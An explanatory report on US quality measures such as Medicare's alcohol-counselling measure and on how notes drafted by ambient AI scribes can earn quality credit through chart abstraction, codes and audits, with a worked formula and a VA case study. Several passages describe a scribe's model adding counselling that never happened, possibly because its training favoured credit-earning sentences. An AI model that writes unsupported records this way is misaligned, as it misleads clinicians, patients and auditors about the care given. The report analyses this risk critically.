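# Quality measures credited from AI-written clinical notes

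## Quality measures, clinical notes and AI scribes

Health insurers and government agencies in the United States use quality measures to grade doctors, clinics and health plans. Many of these measures count how often clinicians did something guidelines recommend, such as advising a smoker to quit. A conversation leaves little other evidence, so the proof that it happened usually comes from the patient's medical record. Since 2023, AI software has drafted a growing part of that record from recordings of visits.

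A fifty-year-old man comes in for a check-up and fills in a short questionnaire about alcohol. His score indicates unhealthy drinking. His note for the day contains the sentence "Counselled on alcohol use and ways to cut down", and the clinic takes credit for counselling him. The doctor may have spent ten minutes on the subject, told him on the way out to drink less beer, or forgotten to mention it. The sentence is the same in each case, so nobody outside the room can tell which happened.

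The man is fictional, but the measure is real, and CMS's *Quality ID #431 (CBE 2152)* (2025) sets out its rules for 2026. CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. To earn credit, a clinician has to give "brief counselling" to each adult whose screening shows unhealthy drinking. CMS defines this as one or more sessions, with the minimum length given as 5 to 15 minutes, so a remark at the door would not qualify. The sessions may cover the harms of drinking, ways to cope with risky situations and a personal plan to drink less.

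### What a process measure counts

CMS's *Quality Measures* lists measures of processes, health outcomes, patients' perceptions of their care, and the structure of organisations. The alcohol measure is a process measure, so it counts whether clinicians took a recommended action, not whether the patient's health improved. A man counts as a success if he gets the talk about his drinking and as a failure if he doesn't, whether or not he drinks less afterwards.

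Crediting clinicians for counselling patients about alcohol, rather than for whether the patients drink less, makes some sense. Clinicians control what they do in a visit far more than what a patient does for the rest of the year, and there is good evidence that brief counselling reduces drinking on average. The weakness is in proving that the counselling took place. A blood test produces a laboratory result, whereas a talk about alcohol mostly produces a line in the chart. A measure that relies on that line as evidence is documentation-based.

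The score is a fraction. The denominator is the number of patients the measure applies to, and the numerator is the number of those patients for whom the clinic gets credit. CMS's *Measure Calculations* (2022) calls this a proportion measure because everyone counted in the numerator is also counted in the denominator. CMS calculates three such fractions for the alcohol measure. Suppose a clinic has 200 eligible adults, meaning people who came for at least two visits, or one preventive visit, during the year. It screens 160 of them with a questionnaire that CMS accepts. Thirty of those screened are unhealthy drinkers, and 21 of the 30 have counselling on record.

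| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | 160 screened | 200 eligible | 80% |
| Counselling | 21 with counselling on record | 30 unhealthy drinkers | 70% |
| Both together | 130 who screened negative, plus the 21 | 200 eligible | 75.5% |

CMS scores clinicians on the middle row. Its denominator is so small that three more notes with a sentence about counselling would lift the rate from 70% to 80%.

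The chart can affect the denominator of the rate as well as the numerator, because exclusions and exceptions remove patients from the calculation. According to eCQI Resource Center's *Glossary*, a federal reference on electronic quality measures, an exclusion removes a patient before anyone checks for the action. The alcohol measure excludes people with dementia and people in hospice care. An exception removes a patient only if the action is missing and there is a valid medical, patient or system reason, such as the patient's refusal. The alcohol measure has no exceptions. If it did, and two of the nine uncounselled drinkers qualified, the clinic's rate would be 21 out of 28, or 75%, with no additional counselling.

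It is unclear how often doctors have this conversation. CMS cites several surveys in support of the measure. In one, covering 17 states and the District of Columbia, 77.7% of adults said that a health professional had asked them about alcohol, and 37.2% of binge drinkers recalled counselling on the harms. In another, of an internet panel, only 24.7% of adults said they had been asked. In a survey with 853 physician respondents, 88% said that they usually or always ask new outpatients about drinking. These surveys differ in their years, populations and wording, so the gaps between them don't show how much anyone exaggerated. They also don't provide a firm outside figure to compare with a clinic's 70%.

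### Who sets the measures and what a score is worth

The two most important organisations in the United States are CMS, which decides which measures count towards Medicare payments, and the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that develops many of the measures. NCQA owns the copyright on the alcohol measure that CMS uses. It also maintains HEDIS, a standard set of measures that employers and consumers can use to compare health plans. According to NCQA's *HEDIS Public Comment Overview* (2026), the set contained 93 measures for 2026, and NCQA revises it with the help of expert panels and public comment. Its proposals for 2027 included screening and follow-up for intimate partner violence, and three measures built around goals that matter to the patient. Clinicians do much of the work behind such measures by talking with patients.

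For individual clinicians, the main scheme is Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which adjusts what Medicare pays them. *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary Part III* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, lists the final score weights for the 2027 performance period as 30% for quality, 30% for cost, 25% for the use of electronic records and 15% for improvement activities. A clinician needs 75 points to avoid a pay cut, and CMS has fixed that threshold through 2028, according to its *2026 Quality Payment Program Final Rule Fact Sheet and Policy Comparison Table* (2025).

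One measure is only a small part of that 30%, so three extra sentences about alcohol will seldom decide anyone's pay. But a scribe may draft a clinician's notes on every subject, and if it tends to overstate the care given, that would affect every measure that relies on those notes.

On November 4, 2026, CMS announced that the traditional way of reporting to MIPS will end with the 2031 performance period. Clinicians have until then to move to MIPS Value Pathways, which are sets of measures for a given specialty or condition, or to certain alternative payment models. From 2027 they must also report at least one core measure specific to their specialty.

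Larger sums depend on the ratings of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many people get their Medicare benefits. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026) rates plans that include drug coverage on up to 43 measures. CMS uses cut points to convert a plan's performance on each measure into one to five stars. The results appear on Medicare Plan Finder, where people compare plans before they enrol. The measures returning for 2027 include an assessment of how well older members manage everyday functions. CMS classes it as a process measure and gives it a weight of one, while two measures of whether members' physical and mental health improved or held steady now have a weight of three.

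Plans with an overall rating of four stars or more receive higher payments. *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the cost of these bonuses in 2026 at more than $13 billion. Because the money goes to plans rather than clinics, plans have a reason to press the clinics in their networks for records that earn credit. Pifer Parduhn's *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (2026) reported in November on a proposed rule that may shrink the bonuses but is almost certain to end up in court.

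England has a similar arrangement. Its Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, pays general practices for points earned on a national list of indicators. Practices supply much of the evidence through entries in their own computer records. One long-standing type of indicator, similar in form to the American alcohol measure, has counted smokers whose records show an offer of help to quit.

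### From conversation to signed note

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note with a language model. It is called "ambient" because it listens in the background while doctor and patient talk, so nobody has to dictate. KFF Health News described a half-hour appointment at a practice in Media, Pennsylvania, in which the doctor used a scribe and did not type. At the end, she showed the patient, Urban, a summary with sections for her history, the examination, and the plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. Urban said the scribe "made sure we didn't miss anything".

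*Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026) describes what happens between the conversation and the chart. It is a review by ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department.

1. Record. A microphone picks up the conversation. It misses whatever nobody says aloud, which often includes what the doctor sees or feels during the examination.
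2. Transcribe. Speech recognition software turns the audio into text.
3. Draft. A language model selects from the transcript, rewords it and arranges it under the usual headings of a clinical note. Some products also suggest diagnosis codes, billing codes and orders.
4. Sign. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and approves it for the record. Responsibility for its accuracy stays with the clinician.

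The text before the fourth step is the draft note, and the approved text is the signed note. Quality scores draw on the signed note, but the sentence about alcohol may well have entered at the third step. ASPE notes that a model can leave out things people said at this step, or add things they didn't say. Whether such an addition stays in the signed note depends on how closely the clinician reads the draft.

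### How widely clinicians use scribes

AI scribes are common in American medicine, but the published figures count different things. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and early February 2026, 28% of physicians said they use AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category includes uses other than scribes, and it also misses some scribes because "progress notes" fall under a separate category, which 30% of physicians chose. Growth looked likely to continue, since 61% of physicians who considered AI for billing codes, charts and visit notes relevant to their work either had it already or expected to within the year.

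Hospital figures are higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by two researchers at Emory University, covers the 2,784 US hospitals that used records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, in June 2025. It classed 62.6% of them as adopters. But a hospital qualified if its health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, even if few of the hospital's own doctors had one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the adoption rate was about 70% among non-profit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones.

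The most detailed count comes from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), which covers five academic medical centres that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Of the 8,581 outpatient clinicians in the count, 1,809 (21%) had received access. The share was 7% at Mass General Brigham, whose large size lowers the overall average, and about 45% at the other four centres combined.

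Of the 1,809 clinicians with access to the scribe, 577 used it for at least half of their notes and 780 used it for fewer. The researchers had no usage data for the other 452. Mass General Brigham's news release on the study, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, gives the share of frequent users as "only 32%", which counts everyone with unknown usage as an infrequent user. Among clinicians with known usage, the share is about 43%.

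All these figures are from early 2026 or before, and actual use is probably higher by now. Because doctors with access to a scribe don't always use it, they may still type many of their notes themselves in the year after a clinic adopts one, and the clinic's quality score for that year combines typed and AI-written notes.

### More care or only more text

Suppose the clinic with 30 unhealthy drinkers starts using an AI scribe, and a year later, with another 30 such patients, it has counselling on record for 24 instead of 21. Its rate rises from 70% to 80%, and CMS receives the same figure whatever the reason for the rise. The doctors, no longer typing, may have talked about drinking with three more patients. They may have talked with as many as before, while the scribe recorded three conversations that a hurried doctor would not have written down. Or three notes may describe conversations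 that never took place. Only in the first case did more patients get counselling. The second has some value, because the next doctor has a more accurate record. The third does harm, because the next doctor may skip a conversation that the patient still needs.

The same ambiguity arises in billing. ASPE cites evidence that clinicians with scribes document more diagnoses per visit and bill for more high-level visits. It cautions that this isn't necessarily upcoding, the fraudulent practice of recording sicker patients or more complex work than there was, because the scribe may capture details that earlier notes missed. That caution is fair, but a higher count isn't evidence that the notes are more complete either.

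An AI-written draft can also omit care that was given. If a doctor counsels a patient and the draft leaves it out, the doctor may be too busy to correct the note before signing it, and the clinic's score falls although its care is as good as before. So when a score changes after a clinic starts using a scribe, the first question is whether care changed or only the record of it, and the score alone doesn't show which. If the record now contains care that nobody gave, it also matters whether the model's training favoured sentences that earn credit, the institution set up the software to produce them, or the software made a mistake.

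## How a statement in the chart earns credit

After a doctor signs a note containing "Counselled on alcohol use and ways to cut down", a person or a program has to turn that sentence into an entry in a count before it can affect the clinic's score. This can happen in four ways, which differ in how much they depend on the sentence itself.

| Route | What moves the score | Can an AI-drafted sentence earn credit alone? |
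| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured field | A questionnaire score, ticked box or other coded entry in the record | No. A person or the scribe software has to fill in the field |
| Billing or quality code | A code that the clinic sends to the payer | No. A person or a program has to choose the code |
| Human abstractor | A reviewer who reads the note and accepts the sentence | Yes, once the reviewer accepts it |
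| Software reading text | A program that finds the sentence and converts it into data | Almost. The program has to recognise it, and an auditor may have to approve the data |

A structured field is a place in the electronic record that holds one kind of answer, such as a patient's smoking status. A program can count these answers without interpreting prose. If a scribe drafts only the note, the field stays empty until a nurse, a doctor or the scribe software fills it in. If the software fills it in and the clinician approves everything with one click, entering the answer separately adds little checking.

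Quality codes reach the payer without the clinical note. For the claims version of Medicare's 2025 tobacco measure, clinicians put a quality code on the same claim as the visit (CMS, *Preventive Care and Screening*, 2024). Insurers like this because it saves work. In its *HEDIS Quick Reference Guide*, Wellcare asks clinicians to add CPT II codes, which are for reporting quality rather than for payment, so that it can request fewer medical records. It also reminds them that the chart should reflect every service they bill. But with fewer requests, fewer people read the note behind the code, and the AI scribe that wrote the note may also have suggested the code.

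An AI-drafted sentence earns credit most directly through chart abstraction, in which someone reads the record to decide whether it meets the measure. CMS's *2027 Quality Rating System Measure Technical Specifications* (2026) contains the HEDIS rules for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges. Under these rules, an abstractor counts a service if the patient's legal health record contains the date and evidence that the service took place. An order isn't enough, and neither is a diagnosis or procedure code with nothing else written about it. Excluding bare codes makes sense because they are easy to enter by mistake, but it favours dated prose, which AI scribes produce.

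Software can do the same reading. NCQA's conference notice *Real World Innovation Using Natural Language Processing in HEDIS Operations* describes two health plans, CDPHP and UPMC Health Plan, that use language-processing software in their quality work and now review records year-round.

### Measure 431 from questionnaire to code

The fifty-year-old man with the alcohol questionnaire is eligible for Medicare's measure 431 because his check-up is a preventive visit. For 2026, CMS accepts three ways of screening him:

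- AUDIT, a ten-question form, on which a score of 8 or more indicates unhealthy drinking.
- AUDIT-C, its three-question short form, with a threshold of 4 for men and 3 for women.
- A single question about how many times in the past year the patient had five or more drinks in a day (four for women and for anyone over 65). Once is enough.

Suppose he scores 5 on AUDIT-C. He now belongs in the denominator of the counselling rate. These codes record what happens to him:

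| Finding | Code | Effect on the counselling rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened, unhealthy drinking | G2196 | Enters the denominator |
| Screened, no unhealthy drinking | G2197 | Stays out |
| Not screened | G2199 | Stays out |
| Received brief counselling | G2200 | Success |
| Did not receive it | G2202 | Failure |

For the combined rate, G9621 means the patient screened positive and got counselling, G9622 means the patient screened negative, and G9624 means one of the steps was missing.

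Clinicians who report this version of the measure can use other coded entries in the record instead of these codes, as long as the entries meet the intent of the criteria. Either way, someone at the clinic, or a program, has to decide that the man counts as counselled, and the sentence in his note may be the only evidence. The specification sets a minimum length for the counselling but doesn't require the clinician to record how long it took or to use particular wording in the note.

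The screening requirement is harder to satisfy with loose text. "Drinks socially" isn't a result from any of the three tools. The single question is the most open to error, because a doctor can ask it aloud and leave the scribe to summarise the answer. A man who replies "maybe once, at my brother's wedding" has screened positive. If the draft records this as "no heavy drinking" and a nurse enters a negative result, he drops out of the denominator. At the clinic that counselled 21 of 30 drinkers, losing one uncounselled man this way would raise the rate from 70% to 72.4%.

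An error in the patient's history could have the same effect. Dementia is one of the measure's exclusions, so if a draft recorded a mother's dementia as her son's and someone coded the diagnosis, the son could be removed from the measure.

If a clinic reports on the same patient more than once, CMS uses the most advantageous code. One false report of counselling therefore earns credit for the year, even if the clinic accurately reports no counselling at another visit. If each of three visits had an independent 2% chance of a false report, the chance of at least one would be about 6%.

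The other rule leaves patients with missing reports out of the rate. In CMS's sample calculation, a clinic has 50 patients who are unhealthy drinkers. It reports counselling for 30, no counselling for 10, and nothing for the remaining 10, so CMS divides 30 by 40 and gets 75%. If a scribe helped the clinic complete the missing reports, the rate could fall as low as 60% (if none of those 10 patients had counselling on record) or rise as high as 80% (if all of them did).

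In the version that CMS (2020) published for 2021, chart text could also affect the result through an exception. A documented medical reason for not counselling, such as limited life expectancy, counted under code G2201. CMS has since dropped this exception, so drafting such a reason into the note no longer helps. The threshold on the full AUDIT was also lower in 2021, at 4 instead of 8.

### Tobacco and falls

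Medicare's tobacco measure, number 226, has a similar design. The 2026 claims version, CMS's *Preventive Care and Screening*, covers patients aged 12 and older. It counts those who were screened for tobacco use during the year and, if they use tobacco, received help to quit during that year or the six months before. CMS's *2026 Cross Cutting Quality Measures* lists three ways to report it: on claims, as an electronic measure, or as a clinical quality measure like the alcohol one. The electronic version continues into the 2027 performance period, according to eCQI Resource Center's *Preventive Care and Screening*.

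NCQA's newer tobacco measure for health plans entered HEDIS in 2026. Plans report one rate for screening and another for help to quit. Adults count as helped if they received counselling or if a pharmacy dispensed a medicine for quitting. The pharmacy's record is separate from the doctor's note, so a scribe's mistake can't create it. Counselling needs only a code from an approved list to count. For patients aged 12 to 17, counselling is the only help that counts.

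Ordinary conversation can count as a tobacco screening more easily than as an alcohol screening. In November 2026, NCQA's *FAQ Directory* (2026) confirmed that clinicians don't have to use a standardised question, because codes exist for recording a patient's tobacco status without one. If a patient says "I gave up years ago", the scribe has enough information for the screening, although a person or a program must still enter the code.

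In early 2026 CMS proposed adding this measure to the ratings of exchange plans and removing an older one based on a survey of enrollees about help with quitting. A scribe can help create the record that the new measure relies on, but it can't change a patient's answer to a survey. The survey had faults of its own, because patients forget conversations.

The screening required by Medicare's 2025 electronic falls measure was even closer to ordinary conversation. The measure covered patients aged 65 and older and accepted an assessment of whether the patient had fallen or had trouble with walking or balance. It required no particular tool, so asking "Any falls this year?" could be enough. But the measure counted only coded entries, so a drafted "denies falls" earned no credit until someone coded the result.

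### From reading charts to querying data

For some HEDIS measures, health plans have long been able to use a hybrid method. The plan draws a sample of eligible members and checks its claims and other administrative data for the service. If it finds no record of the service, staff read the member's chart. These members would otherwise count as failures, so most of what staff find raises the score. Staff don't need to read the charts of members who already have credit from a claim.

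NCQA is ending the hybrid method. Eight hybrid measures remained in December 2025, according to its *Digital Quality Transition Update* (2025), and *Notification of Changes for HEDIS®*, a memo from early 2026, kept the proposed end date of measurement year 2029. Care for Older Adults and Transitions of Care will get electronic versions in 2028, and health plans can use either method until the hybrid one ends. NCQA plans to retire a measure of nutrition and exercise counselling for children in 2029 and develop a replacement. Transitions of Care also counts towards the Medicare star ratings, so NCQA is coordinating the measure's move to electronic reporting with CMS (*The HEDIS® Transitions of Care Measure Is Moving to ECDS Reporting*, 2026).

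The replacement for most of these measures is reporting from electronic clinical data systems, or ECDS. Plans can combine claims, electronic health records, registries and other sources, but the data must be structured so that a program can query it. When a measure moves to ECDS, the plan reports on its full eligible population instead of a sample, as NCQA explained when it first set out the timeline.

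By 2029 a plan should no longer be able to raise a hybrid rate by having a reviewer find a sentence in a sampled chart, which is the easiest way for AI-drafted prose to earn credit. NCQA expects the effect on scores to be small, because manual review has been adding less and less to most hybrid rates.

But the change also gives plans and clinics a stronger reason to turn prose into structured data for every patient instead of a sample. NCQA found that electronic health records and other sources besides claims were contributing more of the credit on ECDS measures. In 2024, the average rate for the Tdap vaccine in pregnancy was 59.2% among commercial plans that used only claims, and 70.7% among those that used any other data. The two groups of plans may differ in other ways, but some of the gap probably comes from finding vaccinations that claims had missed. Plans that see such gaps will want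 more data from records, and software that extracts it from notes is an obvious way to get it.

I expect it to become harder for a statement to earn credit if it stays as text, and easier if software converts it into codes or fields. The second effect could well be larger, because a program can process every note without anyone having to read it. The transition will be gradual, though. In August 2026, NCQA told plans in its *FAQ Directory* (2026) that its new format for measure specifications didn't require them to adopt fully digital reporting.

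### What counts as proof and what auditors check

The HEDIS audit tests whether a plan's data match the medical record, which is the final evidence. Auditors could catch false credit, but that isn't the audit's purpose.

The rules are most detailed for supplemental data, which plans use to fill gaps in their claims. CMS sets out two levels of scrutiny:

- Standard data are files that the providers' systems generate electronically, in a layout that stays the same from year to year. The plan doesn't have to supply proof of each service unless the auditor asks for it.
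- Nonstandard data are everything else, including information that staff collect from charts. The auditor picks a sample, and the plan has to back it up with proof from the legal health record, such as a copy of the chart or a screenshot.

For nonstandard data, a clinician must also be accountable for the entry, for example through a signature, and a yes or no on a form isn't enough. Plans can't use patients' survey answers or recordings of phone calls made to ask about past services as proof. This ban shows how much weight the rules give to the chart, though it doesn't cover recordings of the visits themselves.

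A signed note from an AI scribe can meet these requirements because it has a date, a description of the service and a clinician's signature, and is part of the legal record. The guidelines on chart abstraction and on supplemental data do not distinguish sentences typed by a clinician from those drafted by software.

NCQA's ruling against C-CDA documents, which are standardised electronic summaries of a patient's record, probably doesn't apply to signed AI-drafted notes. In January 2026 NCQA's *FAQ Directory* (2026) said that plans can't use C-CDA documents as proof of service because they are "electronically generated" and aren't the record in which the clinician originally documented the care. An AI-drafted note, once signed, is in that original record. NCQA has also begun to score health plans on a set of AI standards, but it confirmed in November 2026 that those points won't affect a plan's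 accreditation status in 2027.

The audit of hybrid measures is small. Under NCQA's *HEDIS MY 2026 Audit Timeline*, auditors will choose measures from each group in May 2027 and check 16 records per measure. If abstractors had wrongly accepted one record in twenty, a random check of 16 would include at least one mistake about 56% of the time. With a larger sample, auditors would find more of these mistakes, but they still wouldn't detect a false sentence that an abstractor had read correctly, because they would read the same sentence and agree.

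Some structured data get even less checking against the source. NCQA validates certain companies that collect and pass on clinical data, and presents this as a way to spare plans further verification against the original record. Validation is a reasonable safeguard against data changing in transit, but it doesn't help if the entry was already wrong when the clinician signed it.

Plans have reasons to take the audit seriously. Auditors must be independent of the plans they audit, and a plan can't report a rate that an auditor finds materially biased, which for most measures means an error of more than 5%. NCQA also has an anonymous hotline for reports of falsified documents. A whistleblower at a clinic could expose counselling that was charted but never given, which comparing data with charts would not reveal.

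The federal regulation on MIPS audits, 42 CFR 414.1390, allows CMS to audit individual clinicians and demand primary source documents, including medical records. An audit can expose a clinic that reported G2200 without support in the chart. If the scribe had written the missing sentence, the clinic could submit the note as support.

### When one model reads what another wrote

Suppose a scribe's language model has drafted the alcohol sentence, and a plan uses a second model to decide whether each signed note meets the measure. The usual way to test the second model would be to compare its answers with those of trained human abstractors on the same notes.

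Such a test is useful, but a high score does not show that the notes are accurate. Suppose 20 notes describe counselling that never took place, and human abstractors give credit for all of them. A reading model that agrees with the abstractors 98% of the time, on these notes as on others, would give credit for 19 or 20, and each credit would count as a correct answer. Improving the model would make it follow the notes more closely, and so pass on their errors slightly more often.

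A reading model could still be stricter than a hurried human reviewer. A plan could set it to reject "counselled on alcohol use" unless the note also says how long the talk lasted and what it covered, which would be closer to CMS's definition. The model could also read every chart and flag clinics where the same sentence appears in nearly every chart. But clinics would notice which notes failed and could change their scribe's template to add the missing details. If the scribe then added those details whether or not they were true, the stricter rule would make false statements longer without preventing them.

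The two models may also make the same mistakes, particularly if one company supplies both or they are built on the same underlying model. If both treat handing over a leaflet as counselling, the second won't correct the first. A human abstractor might make that mistake too, but probably not as consistently across thousands of charts.

The National Quality Forum's draft report *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025) gives guidance on developing and selecting measures that use AI for accountability programmes. A sensible requirement for counselling measures would be to test every step from visit to score, not just the step from note to score. Doing so requires evidence from outside the note, such as a recording of the visit.

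## Separating more care from more recording

A clinic's counselling score depends on how many patients the doctors talked to, and also on what the charts say about the patients they did and didn't talk to. A short formula separates these:

M = C × r + (1 − C) × f

The measured rate, M, is the percentage the clinic reports. Delivered care, C, is the share of eligible patients who received counselling. The recording rate, r, is the share of counselled patients whose charts record the counselling in a form that earns credit. The false-credit rate, f, is the share of uncounselled eligible patients whose charts record counselling.

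The formula adds up two groups of patients who earn credit. A share C of all patients received counselling, and a share r of those earn credit, which gives C × r. The other 1 − C received no counselling, but a share f of them earn credit anyway, which adds (1 − C) × f. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests, where r is the test's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate.

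Suppose a clinic counsels 60% of its unhealthy drinkers, records 70% of that counselling, and wrongly credits 5% of the patients it didn't counsel. Its measured rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%. Here are three ways the rate could then rise:

| Case | C | r | f | Measured rate | False entries per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% | 2 |
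| More care | 92% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 0.4 |
| Fuller and looser recording | 60% | 95% | 20% | 65% | 8 |
| Fuller recording only | 60% | 95% | 5% | 59% | 2 |

The second and third rows produce the same score, but doctors counsel about 32 more patients in every hundred in the second row and no additional patients in the third. Of the 21 extra points in the third row, 15 come from conversations that used to go unrecorded and 6 from conversations that never happened. The last row shows what a clinic should hope for from an accurate AI scribe, which is a truer record and a score 15 points higher, with no improvement in care.

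How much each term affects the score depends on how much care the clinic gives. An increase in false credit, f, raises the score more when the clinic counsels fewer patients. A ten-point rise in f adds 4 points to the score if the clinic counsels 60% of its patients, but 8 points if it counsels only 20%.

M alone can't show which term moved, because it is one number that depends on three unknowns. A score of 65% is compatible with a clinic that counsels everyone and records 65% of it, and also with one that counsels nobody and invents 65%. If someone measures r and f on a sample of visits, the formula can be turned round to estimate care:

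C = (M − f) / (r − f)

The sample has to come from the same period as the score. If the clinic in the third row used r and f from before it changed its recording, it would get 92%, even though its doctors still counsel 60%.

Researchers face this problem whenever they judge a programme by its records. *Screening and Counseling for Unhealthy Alcohol Use in Primary Care Practices* gives a recent example. At the start, none of the practices systematically provided or documented brief counselling. Six months later, the estimated share of patients with documented counselling after a positive screen had risen from zero to 32.3% (95% interval 13.3% to 51.4%). The initial zero means that C × r was zero, which would be true if no doctor counselled patients about drinking, or if some did but never recorded it in a countable form. Much of the rise is probably new care, since the practices had no system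 for counselling before, but it is hard to say how much without evidence from outside the chart.

### The Veterans Administration's alcohol measure

The Veterans Administration (VA), which runs the federal health system for US military veterans, introduced a similar performance measure for alcohol counselling in 2007. In 2008 it added a reminder to its electronic records that alerted clinicians when a patient scored 5 or more on AUDIT-C, the three-question alcohol screen. The reminder guided the conversation, and when clinicians used it to document counselling, it inserted text that met the measure's requirements. Among patients who screened positive, the share with documented counselling rose from 6% in 2006 to 29% in 2008. The VA set its facilities a benchmark of 62% for 2010.

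To find out whether care had also increased, researchers used a confidential survey that the VA mails to a random sample of its patients. Some copies asked whether a VA doctor or other provider had, in the past 12 months, "advised you about your drinking". They matched the answers to the electronic records of 5,413 men who had screened positive at a clinic in the year before.

Between 2009 and 2012, documented counselling rose from 59.4% to 83.0%. Patient-reported counselling went from 66.1% to 70.1%, a rise of 4.0 points (95% interval −2.3 to 10.3), so it may not have changed.

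Because they had both sources for each man, the researchers could also sort the men into four groups:

| Patient reported counselling | Provider documented it | Change in share of all men, 2009 to 2012 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | +18.7 points | 11.7 to 25.7 |
| Yes | No | −14.7 points | −20.8 to −8.5 |
| No | Yes | +4.9 points | 0.0 to 9.9 |
| No | No | −9.0 points | −13.5 to −4.4 |

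The group of men who reported being counselled and had it documented grew, while the group who reported counselling that wasn't documented shrank by nearly as much. The researchers concluded that clinicians were mainly documenting counselling they had already been giving. If clinicians had simply counselled more men and documented it, patient reports should have risen alongside the records. If they had mostly documented counselling they hadn't given, the group with documented counselling that the patient didn't report should have grown the most.

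The figures support "mainly". Documentation rose 23.6 points, made up of 18.7 points for counselling that the patient also reported and 4.9 points for entries that the patient didn't confirm. The 18.7 points combine a 14.7-point fall in undocumented counselling with a 4.0-point rise in reported counselling. So about 62% of the rise in documentation matches better recording, 17% matches more counselling and 21% matches unconfirmed entries. These are net changes between samples of different men, so they don't show what happened to any individual.

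### How much false credit the VA figures allow

Unconfirmed entries rose by 4.9 points (p = 0.056). This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that false credit did not rise. If the true rise were 9.9 points, the top of the confidence interval, unconfirmed entries would account for about 42% of the rise in documentation.

The 4.9 points are also a share of all the men, whereas f is a share of only those who received no counselling. About a third of the men reported none, so the same change is much larger as a share of that group.

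If patient report is assumed to be true for now, r and f can be estimated for each year. The overall rates and the changes in the table leave only the share of men in the first group in 2009 undetermined. That share must be between 34.4% and 51.4%, because any other value would give some group a negative number of men. To choose a value, this report uses a related VA study of the same years but a different selection of men, in which 72.9% of the men with documented counselling also reported it. Applying this percentage to 2009 gives the middle columns below.

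| | 2009, estimate | 2012, estimate | 2009, possible range | 2012, possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording rate (r) | 66% | 88% | 52% to 78% | 76% to 100% |
| False-credit rate (f) | 47% | 70% | 24% to 74% | 43% to 100% |

The levels of r and f are uncertain, but their increases vary little across the whole range, from 22 to 24 points for r and from 20 to 26 for f. Documentation rose about as much among men who said they hadn't been counselled as among men who said they had. With the middle estimates in the formula, the increase in r accounts for about 15 points of the rise in documentation, the increase in f for 7 or 8, and the increase in C for less than one.

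This is less reassuring than the researchers' summary. Clinicians appear more likely to have documented counselling for nearly everyone who triggered the reminder than to have added only the conversations they had failed to write down.

Sampling error makes the estimate of f uncertain, but one of the clearer results supports the same conclusion. The group with neither a report nor a record shrank by 9.0 points, and the interval for that change is well away from zero. That drop must be matched by a combined rise in the men who reported counselling (4.0 points) and the men with an unconfirmed entry (4.9 points). Either rise could be close to zero, but not both. So patients reported more counselling, clinicians credited more counselling that patients didn't report, or both. Four years of data from 5,413 men aren't enough to determine the proportions.

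### What patients remember

All of this assumes the patient's answer is correct, but patients forget. They may also not recognise a gentle question about drinking as advice, or may assume that a doctor they like must have advised them. Studies that use recordings or trained actors don't rely on patients' memory, but they cost more and are usually much smaller.

Patients' forgetting can by itself make a survey show false credit where there is none. Suppose clinicians counsel 80% of patients, record 90% of that counselling and never make a false entry. If a fifth of the counselled patients forget, 36 in every 100 patients will report no counselling, 20 because they had none and 16 because they forgot. About 14 of those 16 will have an entry in the chart. A researcher who trusted the survey would calculate a false-credit rate of 40%, when the true rate is zero. The estimates of 47% and 70% for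 the VA are therefore probably too high.

The researchers replied that they were looking at trends, and saw no reason why patients' memories should get better or worse because VA managers had a target to meet. If recall is equally unreliable every year, a change in the survey should still reflect a change in care. This is a good argument about the direction of the change, but unreliable recall also makes a real change look smaller. If 80% of counselled patients report being counselled, and so do 40% of uncounselled ones, a ten-point rise in counselling raises the survey figure by only four points. The VA's figure rose by 4.0 points. The survey is therefore compatible with a useful increase in counselling, but is not strong evidence of one.

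A shorter gap between visit and survey should reduce forgetting. In 2013 and 2014, researchers surveyed patients of VA primary care clinics in Greater Los Angeles an average of 15 days after a positive screen. Of the patients who reported counselling, 93% had it documented, which suggests that by then clinicians left little counselling undocumented. But only 63% of those with documented counselling reported receiving any. If fading memory were the main cause of the mismatch, this share should have been higher than the 72.9% in the study that asked about a whole year, but it was lower. The patients may still have heard something that they didn't regard as advice, but a remark that they don't recall as counselling two weeks later might not meet Medicare's definition of brief counselling.

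The 37% of entries that patients didn't confirm is a share of the documented patients, while f is a share of the uncounselled ones. If half of the Los Angeles patients reported counselling, the two percentages imply an f of about 55%. If 60% did, f would be about 82%. Similarly, the percentage of AI-drafted statements that are false doesn't by itself show how many uncounselled patients now have a note saying they were counselled.

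The main VA study has other weak points. Only about half of the patients returned the survey, and the response rate fell from 55% to 48% over the period. Men who said they hadn't drunk in the past year skipped the counselling question, so the sample may exclude some who stopped drinking after a doctor's advice. The researchers counted only counselling documented through coded entries, not free text in notes. That probably matters little, since the VA's own reviewers, who read samples of notes by hand, found similar rates of 53% in 2009 and 81% in 2012.

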